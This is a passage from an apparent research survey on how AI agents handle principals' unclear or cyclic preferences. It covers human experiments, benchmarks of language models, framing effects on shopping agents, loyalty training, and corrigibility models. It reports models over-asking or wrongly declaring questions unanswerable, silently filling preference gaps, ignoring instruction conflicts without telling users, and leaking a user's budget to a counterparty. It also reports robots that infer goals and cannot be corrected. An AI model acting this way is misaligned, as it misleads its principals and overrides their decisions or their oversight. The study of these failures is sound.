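People have been harder to persuade to follow the independence axiom. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people Allais's problem and another that tests the same principle. Each person then read an argument for the opposite of their own choice in Allais's problem and decided again. Most had broken the axiom, and few changed their minds. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing, and rated the argument against independence more convincing. The study was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test with 147 people and real money. Bayle and colleagues report that violations again persisted after participants had read Savage's case for the axiom.

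Misunderstanding may not fully explain these choices. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that trained people in three rules, including independence, and tested their understanding. Among those who understood all three, the largest group still chose as Allais had predicted. Savage, who changed his answer after rewriting the gambles, may not have been typical.

An agent should not infer people's attitude to one axiom from their attitude to another. The tenant may accept transitivity but reject independence. Expected utility would then be wrong about the tenant because it requires independence, and SSB utility would be wrong because it drops transitivity as well as independence.

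### Showing people both versions

The traveller's problem calls for a different kind of experiment. They have given two prices for the same policy, so an agent can show them both descriptions without explaining an axiom. Two earlier studies tried this by describing outcomes as lives saved, as lives lost, or both ways at once. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the choices of people who saw both descriptions fell between those of the other two groups. If the traveller reacted similarly, they would name a price between €40 and €60, which may not settle what to do at €50.

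Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to do it again. Each student saw the same investments in seven formats, such as a full decision tree or a short list of final payouts with their probabilities. Whenever two answers conflicted, the students saw both and had to say whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. They could change either answer, both or neither. As a check, students also went through the same procedure for some pairs of answers that already agreed.

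Among the students who came back, the procedure led to a consistent pair of answers in 46% of conflicts. They changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts between formats that occurred fell from 22% to 8%.

When people changed an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Only the first group was clearly correcting an error. The second group may have formed a new preference during the experiment, as one would expect if people construct their preferences when asked. When people kept both answers, 57% said the situations really were different, and 25% said the options were equally good to them.

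One kind of conflict did not become rarer. In about 14% of cases, at both the start and the end, students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may care about the safe amount they gave up. If so, an agent that ignored this history would remove something these students wanted to keep.

Cycles fell from 38% of the cases where they could have occurred to 5%, but the procedure made that result likely. Students with a cycle saw a message saying that the experimenters could not work out how to rank their options, along with a form for ranking them without ties. Completing the form removed the cycle. Students could keep it only by ticking a box refusing to rank the options, which they did in 27% of cases. Before the investment choices, the same students had read about a man with cyclic preferences among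 three prizes, and more than half said they could imagine feeling that way.

If students had been uncovering settled preferences when they corrected their answers, their final answers in the two sessions should have agreed much more often than their first answers did. Among those who faced the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as a sign that people were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions, but it is small, and many of the answers that people had made consistent within a session still differed from one session to the next.

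### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments involved a real AI agent. The rules were simple enough to draw with three coloured circles, so participants could see what they were agreeing to. Each rule would also make at most one paid choice. An agent that repairs a principal's preferences might use a method the principal can't check and apply it to hundreds of decisions. People might trust such an agent less than a simple rule, or they might defer to it more, as some participants seem to have deferred to any rule they were shown.

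The stakes were small as well. The largest prize was $30 in the American laboratory and €60 in the German one, and the retirement investments were large but hypothetical. With more at stake, people might choose more carefully and make fewer mistakes for an agent to correct. They might also be less willing to let a rule choose for them.

Finally, all the choices were about gambles or investments with monetary outcomes. The tenant's reasons have nothing to do with chance or regret. In the experiments described here, nobody with a cycle like the tenant's was asked whether they wanted it repaired, or which of their answers they would give up.

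## What do current AI agents do with unclear or conflicting preferences?

No one appears to have published a test of an AI agent whose principal has truly cyclic preferences. Some theorists assume that no such principal exists. For example, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) allows cycles in a group's preferences but assumes that individuals have none, because otherwise nobody could align a model with even one person.

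Researchers have, however, tested language models on related problems, such as preferences that leave a question open and instructions that contradict each other. They have also measured how much a seller's wording affects an AI shopper's choices. The results vary widely between models, and newer versions have replaced some of the models tested.

### Filling a gap with an unstated rule

If a person likes apples best, then pears, then plums, then figs, that ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, using rankings of 50 items.

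The models were nearly always right when the ranking settled the question, but they usually answered even when it didn't, choosing the bundle with the highest-ranked item. This happened even when the choice was between one item and more than 20 others. No model recognised more than 20% of these questions as unanswerable.

A model could reasonably make an assumption and tell the user about it, but the models rarely did so. On one set of questions, counting those answers as correct would have raised the best score to only 23%. Letting the models write programs didn't help either, because they built the same assumption into the code.

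Some people may well care most about getting their favourite item, but nobody had told the models this. An agent that fills a gap this way adds to its principal's preferences, much as a repair does, and the principal may never find out.

Another of their tests is closer to the tenant's case. The models received a list of pairwise comparisons among as many as 100 items and had to decide whether the person preferred one item to another. In some cases, no chain of comparisons linked the two items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised these cases when the question was open-ended. In some answers, Claude and Gemini assumed that the user had made a typing error and invented a chain. In others, they compared how many items each one had beaten.

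An agent that reasoned like this about the flats might treat the tenant's preference for C over A as a slip and drop it. The test can't show whether it would, because Hosseini and colleagues generated every list from a hidden consistent ranking, so none contained a cycle.

When the models could pick "not enough information to decide" from a list of answers, all four recognised nearly every unanswerable question about these comparisons. But Claude also began to pick it for answerable questions, and its accuracy on those fell from 100% to 33%.

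No flat is best for the tenant, and Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models problems with no solution. In one, the model had to pair up the members of two groups so that no two people who weren't paired would both be at least as happy with each other as with their partners. If people are indifferent between some partners, such a pairing may not exist. When no pairing on a list qualified, the models often picked one that met a weaker standard. When told they could report that there was no solution, they did so more often, including when there was one.

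### Asking when the answer makes no difference

An agent can also be too cautious. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify when they need more information. In one task, a group is choosing a flat and one comparison is missing. If the same flat wins whichever way that comparison goes, the agent should choose it. If the winner depends on the comparison, the agent should ask. In other tasks, no option meets the requirements, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

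Half of the 4,320 tasks called for immediate action, and the rest required a question or a change. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 93% of the tasks. It got 14% of the immediate-action tasks wrong but fewer than 1% of the rest, so 303 of its 321 errors came in tasks where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors (468 of 551) in those tasks.

These models err in the opposite direction from the ones that filled gaps with assumptions. They are newer, but they also had different instructions. Li and colleagues told them that asking was one of the possible responses, while the other study used open-ended questions without that hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers changed a lot when it had a list to pick from, which suggests that the instructions explain much of the difference.

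Li and colleagues also reduced the errors in two steps. On half of the tasks, they first specified exactly what each response had to contain, then also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% with the specification and to 97.6% with the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86% to 91% and then to 94%.

The tenant's agent could use the same check before asking about the cycle. If the list had a fourth flat that the tenant preferred to A, B and C, the agent would rent that flat however the cycle was resolved, so it would have no reason to ask about the other three.

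### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

Models often recognise a contradiction and carry on without telling the user. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 sets of instructions for *ConInstruct* and added requirements that contradicted them. One set required an email to have exactly five sentences, and later at least ten.

When asked directly whether instructions conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on a measure that counts both missed conflicts and false alarms. When asked to carry out the instructions, it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 85% at detecting conflicts, but when instructions contained one or two conflicts, it proceeded without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

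*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap in models given two incompatible personas to adopt. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers, though most of those answers mentioned only a tension. On ordinary tasks, half of their answers didn't mention the conflict at all.

Telling agents to look for conflicts changes this behaviour but also causes false alarms. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of cases with a conflict and 40% of cases without one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 28%.

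The models that didn't mention the conflict also tended to follow whichever of the two requirements came later. These were writing tasks, so it is unclear whether agents treat preferences the same way. If they did, the order of the tenant's answers could decide which flat they got. Suppose the tenant says A is better than B, then B is better than C, and finally C is better than A. An agent that let the later answers override the first would rank the flats B, C, A and rent B. It would have dropped the preference for A over B, the tenant's strongest at €300, without giving them a chance to object.

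### Inconsistencies that the agent adds

In the cases so far, the agent had the principal's actual comparisons or instructions. In practice, it may have only a rough description of what the principal wants, which a language model then turns into prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether such prices were consistent with each other in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026).

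Ford and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. In some questions, the models had to state the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they saw two offers and had to state how much the price of the second would have to change before the person was indifferent between them. The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of random variation.

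They first applied the cycle-sum test from the tenant's example, comparing each model's direct estimate of the difference between two offers with the sum of its estimates by way of a third offer. The two figures differed by more than chance would explain in 69% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for Qwen 3.6 27B.

Answers to the two kinds of question also conflicted. If a person would pay $30 more for one room than for another, they should be indifferent between them when that room costs $30 more. Depending on the model, the answers failed this test in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 13%, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

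For every model, no single set of values could reproduce all the average answers. The best-fitting values typically missed by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms.

An agent can therefore act inconsistently for a principal whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose a second tenant values A at €300 more than B, and B at €200 more than C, so A is worth €500 more than C. The agent estimates the first two differences correctly but puts the third at €450. A broker could pay the agent €451 to swap A for C, then charge €199 to swap C for B and €299 to swap B for A. The tenant would have the original flat and €47 less. The agent ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle, but still accepts a first swap that the tenant would have refused because €451 is less than €500.

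Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results don't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. They also asked each question without showing the model its earlier answers, and an agent that kept a record of its answers might be more consistent.

The agent could also fit one set of values to its estimates, for example with HodgeRank's least-squares method, and use those values throughout. This would be much easier to defend than repairing the tenant's answers, because the inconsistent numbers are the agent's own guesses. But the agent would have to record which figures came from the principal and which it estimated, or the same procedure could erase a cycle in the principal's actual preferences.

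### Is it better to describe preferences or to demonstrate them?

A principal can tell an agent what they want or let it learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in a study of 267 adults in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between gambles and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to predict each person's choices in 13 new problems. One was given only the earlier choices and the other only the instructions.

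| Information given to the agent | Share of new choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices worked slightly better than written instructions on average, and two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. The last row suggests that instructions can carry nearly as much information as choices, but that people have trouble writing such instructions. Instructions still worked better for 28% of people, compared with 46% for choices.

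The agent with choices had the greatest advantage over the agent with instructions for people whose choices often showed patterns that violate the independence axiom. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns in each person's first 13 choices. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who showed none of the patterns.

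People were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. When one agent was more accurate, only 56% chose it, which is not clearly better than chance. So an agent that asks its principal which method to use may not get a reliable answer.

When a person's instructions and choices pointed to different options, an agent that had both sided with the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude, but only 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that this is because Anthropic's training places more emphasis on goals that users state, but they didn't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a person whose instructions and choices conflict could get different results by switching models.

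Ellis and Huang fitted a simple expected utility model with random errors to each person's first 13 choices. This model, which assumes consistent preferences, predicted 75% of their new choices, just as well as the AI did. Imposing consistency therefore did not reduce accuracy here, on average. That gives some support to repair as a way of predicting what people will choose, but these were choices between gambles, and the participants weren't selected for having cyclic preferences.

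An agent can also predict a person's choice without serving them well. In this experiment, an agent scores a point for copying a mistake that the person would want to correct. If an agent saw the traveller buy insurance only from websites that mention losing the fare, it could learn the €60 price without finding out about the €40 one.

### How much is a seller's wording worth?

The agent may respond to a seller's wording even if the principal wouldn't. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that ratings, prices, product order and small nudges all swayed AI shopping agents significantly more than they sway people.

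Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures the sentence's value to the seller. Here are the results for headphones with three kinds of sentence.

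| Model | "chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |

An agent may have good reason to respond to the first two sentences, since popularity and expert approval can be signs of quality. The last column is a purer case of framing, because the other product's description stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would still accept a 22% higher price for the product with the more favourable wording. An agent with this weakness could choose a €120 insurance policy over an identical one at €100.

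Other changes of form, such as giving a percentage instead of a fraction, did not affect the same model. The wording about returns did not affect Llama 3.3 70B, but wording about experts or popularity did. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent unaffected by one kind of wording will be unaffected by another.

The percentages also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. It kept choosing the favourably worded headphones even at more than twice the price, which probably reflects its low sensitivity to price more than the effect of the wording.

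GPT-4o also chose whichever product came first 56% of the time across all the tests, and about 65% of the time when the descriptions gave it little basis for choosing.

Most of these models are old by current standards, and rewording the task changed some results by up to eight percentage points. The prompt also gave no information about the customer beyond what they wanted to buy. An agent that knew its principal's priorities might pay less attention to the seller's. Still, an agent with such a bias could let sellers exploit a traveller through framing, even if the traveller has one settled price for cancellation cover.

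### Does training for loyalty help?

A broker can exploit the tenant more easily if the broker knows how much the tenant values each swap. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep such information private when dealing with someone whose interests differ from the user's. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease requirements. The researchers also tested whether agents made the right decision when given material that contained manipulative content, such as fabricated endorsements or false urgency.

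They then trained three small models to do better. During negotiations, another AI model tried to work out the principal's private information from each reply. Training rewarded replies that advanced the principal's task and revealed little. For the manipulation tasks, it rewarded making the decision that the genuine evidence supported and giving reasons based on that evidence.

| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
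|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 6% | 71% |
| Marin 8B, before training | 57% | 52% |
| Marin 8B, after training | 13% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 19% | 66% |

The leakage figures give more weight to more sensitive information. All three models leaked much less after training and also made more progress on their principals' tasks, so they weren't protecting secrets just by refusing to talk. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training.

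Prompting a model to be loyal had mixed effects. It halved the leakage from Llama 3.1 8B and helped Qwen3 4B resist manipulation more than training did, but it made GPT-5.5's decisions slightly worse.

An agent trained this way could protect the tenant by hiding the €100, €200 and €300 limits from the broker. The training wouldn't stop it from accepting the swaps if the broker guessed those limits or found them by trial and error. Huang and colleagues also didn't test what a loyal agent should do for an inconsistent principal. Each of their manipulation tasks had one correct decision, which they worked out from the person's preferences and the genuine evidence, but the tenant's answers don't determine one.

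## Can the agent let the principal settle the conflict?

Letting the tenant decide which answer to give up avoids the objection that the agent is replacing the tenant's judgement with its own. But the agent still chooses which questions to ask, their order and their wording, and those choices can determine which flat the tenant gets.

### Questions that rule out a cycle in advance

*Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to learn a person's preferences from as few simple ranking questions as possible. As Rodemann and colleagues describe the procedure, the system works out after each answer everything that transitivity implies, and it never asks about a pair it has already inferred, so the result cannot contain a cycle. If the questions are asked in a well-chosen order, fewer than 600 are enough to rank 100 flats, whereas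 comparing every pair would take 4,950.

With the tenant's three flats, the agent stops after two questions.

| Questions | What the agent infers | Ranking | Preference the agent never hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over C | A, B, C | C over A (€100) |
| B or C, then C or A | B over A | B, C, A | A over B (€300) |
| C or A, then A or B | C over B | C, A, B | B over C (€200) |

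Even if the tenant answers every question truthfully, whoever orders the questions decides which flat wins. A website that earns a commission on flat B could leave the comparison of A and B until last, knowing that the agent will never get to it. The tenant would get B without a chance to say that A is worth €300 more.

Rodemann and colleagues defend the procedure by arguing that people who break transitivity have often lost track. But the procedure cannot distinguish a tenant who has lost track from one who means all three answers, because any two answers about three flats fit some consistent ranking. To discover a cycle, an agent must ask at least one question whose answer it could have inferred by assuming transitivity.

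Some methods do ask such questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a method that fits scores to the answers so far, then asks the person to compare the leading option with the highest-ranked rival it hasn't yet been compared with. Contradictory answers make the scores less certain, so the method asks more questions before it stops. In simulations, stopping once the leader was probably good enough avoided 11% to 36% of the extra questions allowed. This method would ask the tenant all three questions, but it would treat the cycle as noise around a true set of values. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) presents a tool that would also treat the cycle as noise. It learns a single utility function from comparisons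 for decisions such as choosing a home.

If the agent has to discard one of the three answers, response times may be a better guide than the order of the questions. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that if the times confirm two choices in a cycle, transitivity implies that the third is misleading. This assumes that the person's underlying preferences are transitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found cycles in which all three choices passed a similar test, so response times can't identify a wrong answer in those cycles.

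### Showing the tenant the whole cycle

The agent could instead ask all three questions, show the tenant the answers side by side, and explain that whichever flat it rents, there is another the tenant said they would rather have. It could then offer three responses:

- Change one or more of the answers.
- Choose a flat now and leave the answers alone.
- Leave everything as it is and tell the agent how to choose, for example by drawing lots.

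In experiments, some people revised their choices when they saw a conflict and others kept them, so the agent should let the tenant either revise their answers or keep them. Choosing a flat without changing any answers may be easiest for the tenant, because the agent only needs to know which flat to rent, not how the tenant ranks them all. If the tenant picks C and somebody else rents it first, the agent can still take A over B, as the tenant asked.

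The agent should also accept "I can't compare these two" as an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational, since they may pick at random and choose differently next time. An agent that insists on a choice could therefore create a cycle that wasn't in the principal's preferences.

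Instead of asking the tenant, an agent could guess which answer matters least to them, but current models are not good at this. In *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026), agents searched for a car for simulated customers, but no car met all of a customer's requirements, so the agents had to infer from the conversation which requirement to drop. The best methods matched the customer's priorities only 48% to 56% of the time, depending on the measure.

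### When the question becomes another frame

The traveller's price changes with the seller's wording, and it could just as easily change with the agent's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 1 to 100. Across two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points, although only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

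A question can also help create the preference it asks about. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a study in which people shopping for a sweater formed some preferences only after seeing content about a feature such as the neckline. The paper argues that agents should help people form preferences this way. But an agent that shows the tenant photographs of flat C's large living room before asking about size has influenced the answer.

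Being asked may also make people check less afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, including finding a flat in Chicago. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a stated requirement of the task, such as a limit on costs. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They missed faults more often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. The assistant also tailored its recommendations to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal recommendation.

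Asking repeatedly can also hide a real cycle. Suppose the tenant's preferences are cyclic, but the tenant gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, independently each time. The three answers in a round will then form a consistent ranking 27% of the time. An agent that keeps asking until the answers are consistent has a 79% chance of getting a ranking within five rounds, and any such ranking would come from a mistake. To avoid this, the agent should decide in advance how many rounds to ask and count all of them, including those whose answers form a cycle.

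People also tire of questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead with automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when they were short of time. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Ten approvals in a row of the agent's ranking may be no better evidence of the tenant's preference than one.

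Several safeguards follow from these findings. The agent can vary the order of its questions and describe a benefit and a drawback of every option, as Zheng and colleagues did. It can show the traveller both descriptions of the insurance together, with the price and the exact payout. It can also ask only when the answer would change what it does, which some current models fail to do.

### A robot that infers instead of obeying

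In 2017, AI researchers used a simple mathematical model to study when a machine should follow a person's orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The person sometimes gives a bad order, with a probability that falls as the order gets worse:

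P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β).

When β is close to zero, the person almost always gives the best order, and when β is very large, the orders are random. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action].

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the person's values, never has a negative Δ. The robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Suppose a tenant with a consistent ranking picks the better of two flats 70% of the time. An agent that follows the majority of three independent orders is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one that obeys the latest order.

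The result depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, robots that ignored some of the features people cared about could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. For example, an agent that knows about rent and commute but not size, and assumes that people like low rents and short commutes, would treat the tenant's choice of flat C as a mistake every time, because A is better on both. Robots that considered irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

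They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model could explain each order on its own. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. The tenant's answers would pass this test, because each one alone makes sense for someone who cares enough about rent, commute or size. Yet the model gives each feature a fixed weight, and no fixed weights fit all three answers. An agent using the most likely weights would rate the flats as equal, as a reward model does, and would have no warning that its model was wrong.

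*Human irrationality* (2021) later found in simulations that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even a tiny error in the model can lead to very wrong conclusions about what the person wants. But their worst case involves a contrived person who behaves oddly in exactly the situations the robot observed. They also proved that, under conditions many ordinary biases satisfy, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model. They assumed that each person has one true set of values, so this result doesn't apply to the tenant.

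Benavoli and colleagues revisit whether a robot will let a person overrule it. They prove that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will remain under supervision only if it tracks how unsure it is about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and the robot infers the person's goal from their moves. The best move for building the person's shape is also a good move for building the other. If the robot starts with probability b that the person wants their actual shape, seeing that move raises the probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. Lazarski and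 Fernández Fisac propose a robot that interprets moves as deliberate signals. A tenant can talk to the agent, so the agent should let a direct correction override anything it has inferred from past choices.

### Instructions given in advance

The principal could avoid repeated questions by giving the agent a standing instruction, for example to repair conflicts over small purchases and ask about large ones. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for an agent to bind itself to such rules, which is that people can plan better when they know how an assistant will react.

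People may be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people supervising an AI agent through a simulated day. Some wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until the agent wanted to act. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who were asked about every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when the agent asked. The systems differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the lower blocking rate.

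A useful instruction therefore has to specify how to resolve the conflict. For the tenant, "drop the answer I put the smallest amount on" does this and leads to flat A, whereas "make my preferences consistent" leaves open which answer to drop. For the traveller, "use the lower of my two prices" means declining the cover at €50. The traveller might have written a different instruction after reading about lost fares, so the agent should ask for the instruction when no seller's page is open.

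The instruction also needs a limit on total spending. If the tenant let the agent make any swap costing less than €100 without asking, the broker could charge €99 for each of the three swaps and collect €297 a round.

### Telling the principal, and undoing the repair

An agent that repairs preferences should keep the original answers and report what it changed. It might tell the tenant, "I ranked A above C, although you told me you prefer C by €100." This is more useful than saying it has "optimised" the tenant's preferences, because the tenant can see what to object to. Keeping the original answers also lets the agent go back to the tenant's stated preference for C when only A and C are left.

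The agent can undo a repair at any time by restoring the original answer, but it can't always undo what it did because of the repair, such as signing a two-year lease. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing people whether they can reverse an action, and asking for extra confirmation when they can't. The agent could reserve a flat with free cancellation and tell the tenant afterwards, but it should ask before signing a lease. If the tenant doesn't object to a reported repair, the agent still shouldn't record the new ranking as the tenant's own, because the tenant may not have read the message.

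### The policies compared

Here is how the main policies perform for the tenant, first when all three flats are free and then when the agent holds A and the broker keeps offering swaps.

| Policy | One choice among free flats | Broker who keeps offering swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out each preference | No answer, or whichever flat the agent compares last | Loses €597 a round |
| Repair by dropping the weakest preference | A, though the tenant prefers C by €100 | Keeps A and pays nothing |
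| Draw lots (maximal lottery) | A 33%, B 17%, C 50% | Safe only if the agent refuses swaps after the draw |
| Ask about each comparison or swap | The same cycle again | Loses €597 a round if the tenant answers as before |
| Show everything and ask once | Whichever flat the tenant picks | The tenant sees the €597 before paying anything |

Asking about each swap gives no protection, because the tenant would approve every step, so the agent has to ask about the whole series. Some AI agents already ask users to approve a plan instead of every step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). However, the agent may not know what the broker will offer next. It can still show the tenant a running total and point out when a swap would bring back a flat they have already given up.

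For a single choice, asking once takes the tenant a few minutes and keeps the agent from overruling any of their answers without consent. But the tenant may be unreachable, or may reply that all three answers stand and the agent should decide. When dealing with the broker, the agent can then keep A at no cost. If all three flats are available and the offers expire tonight, the agent has no neutral option and needs a fallback the tenant agreed to beforehand.
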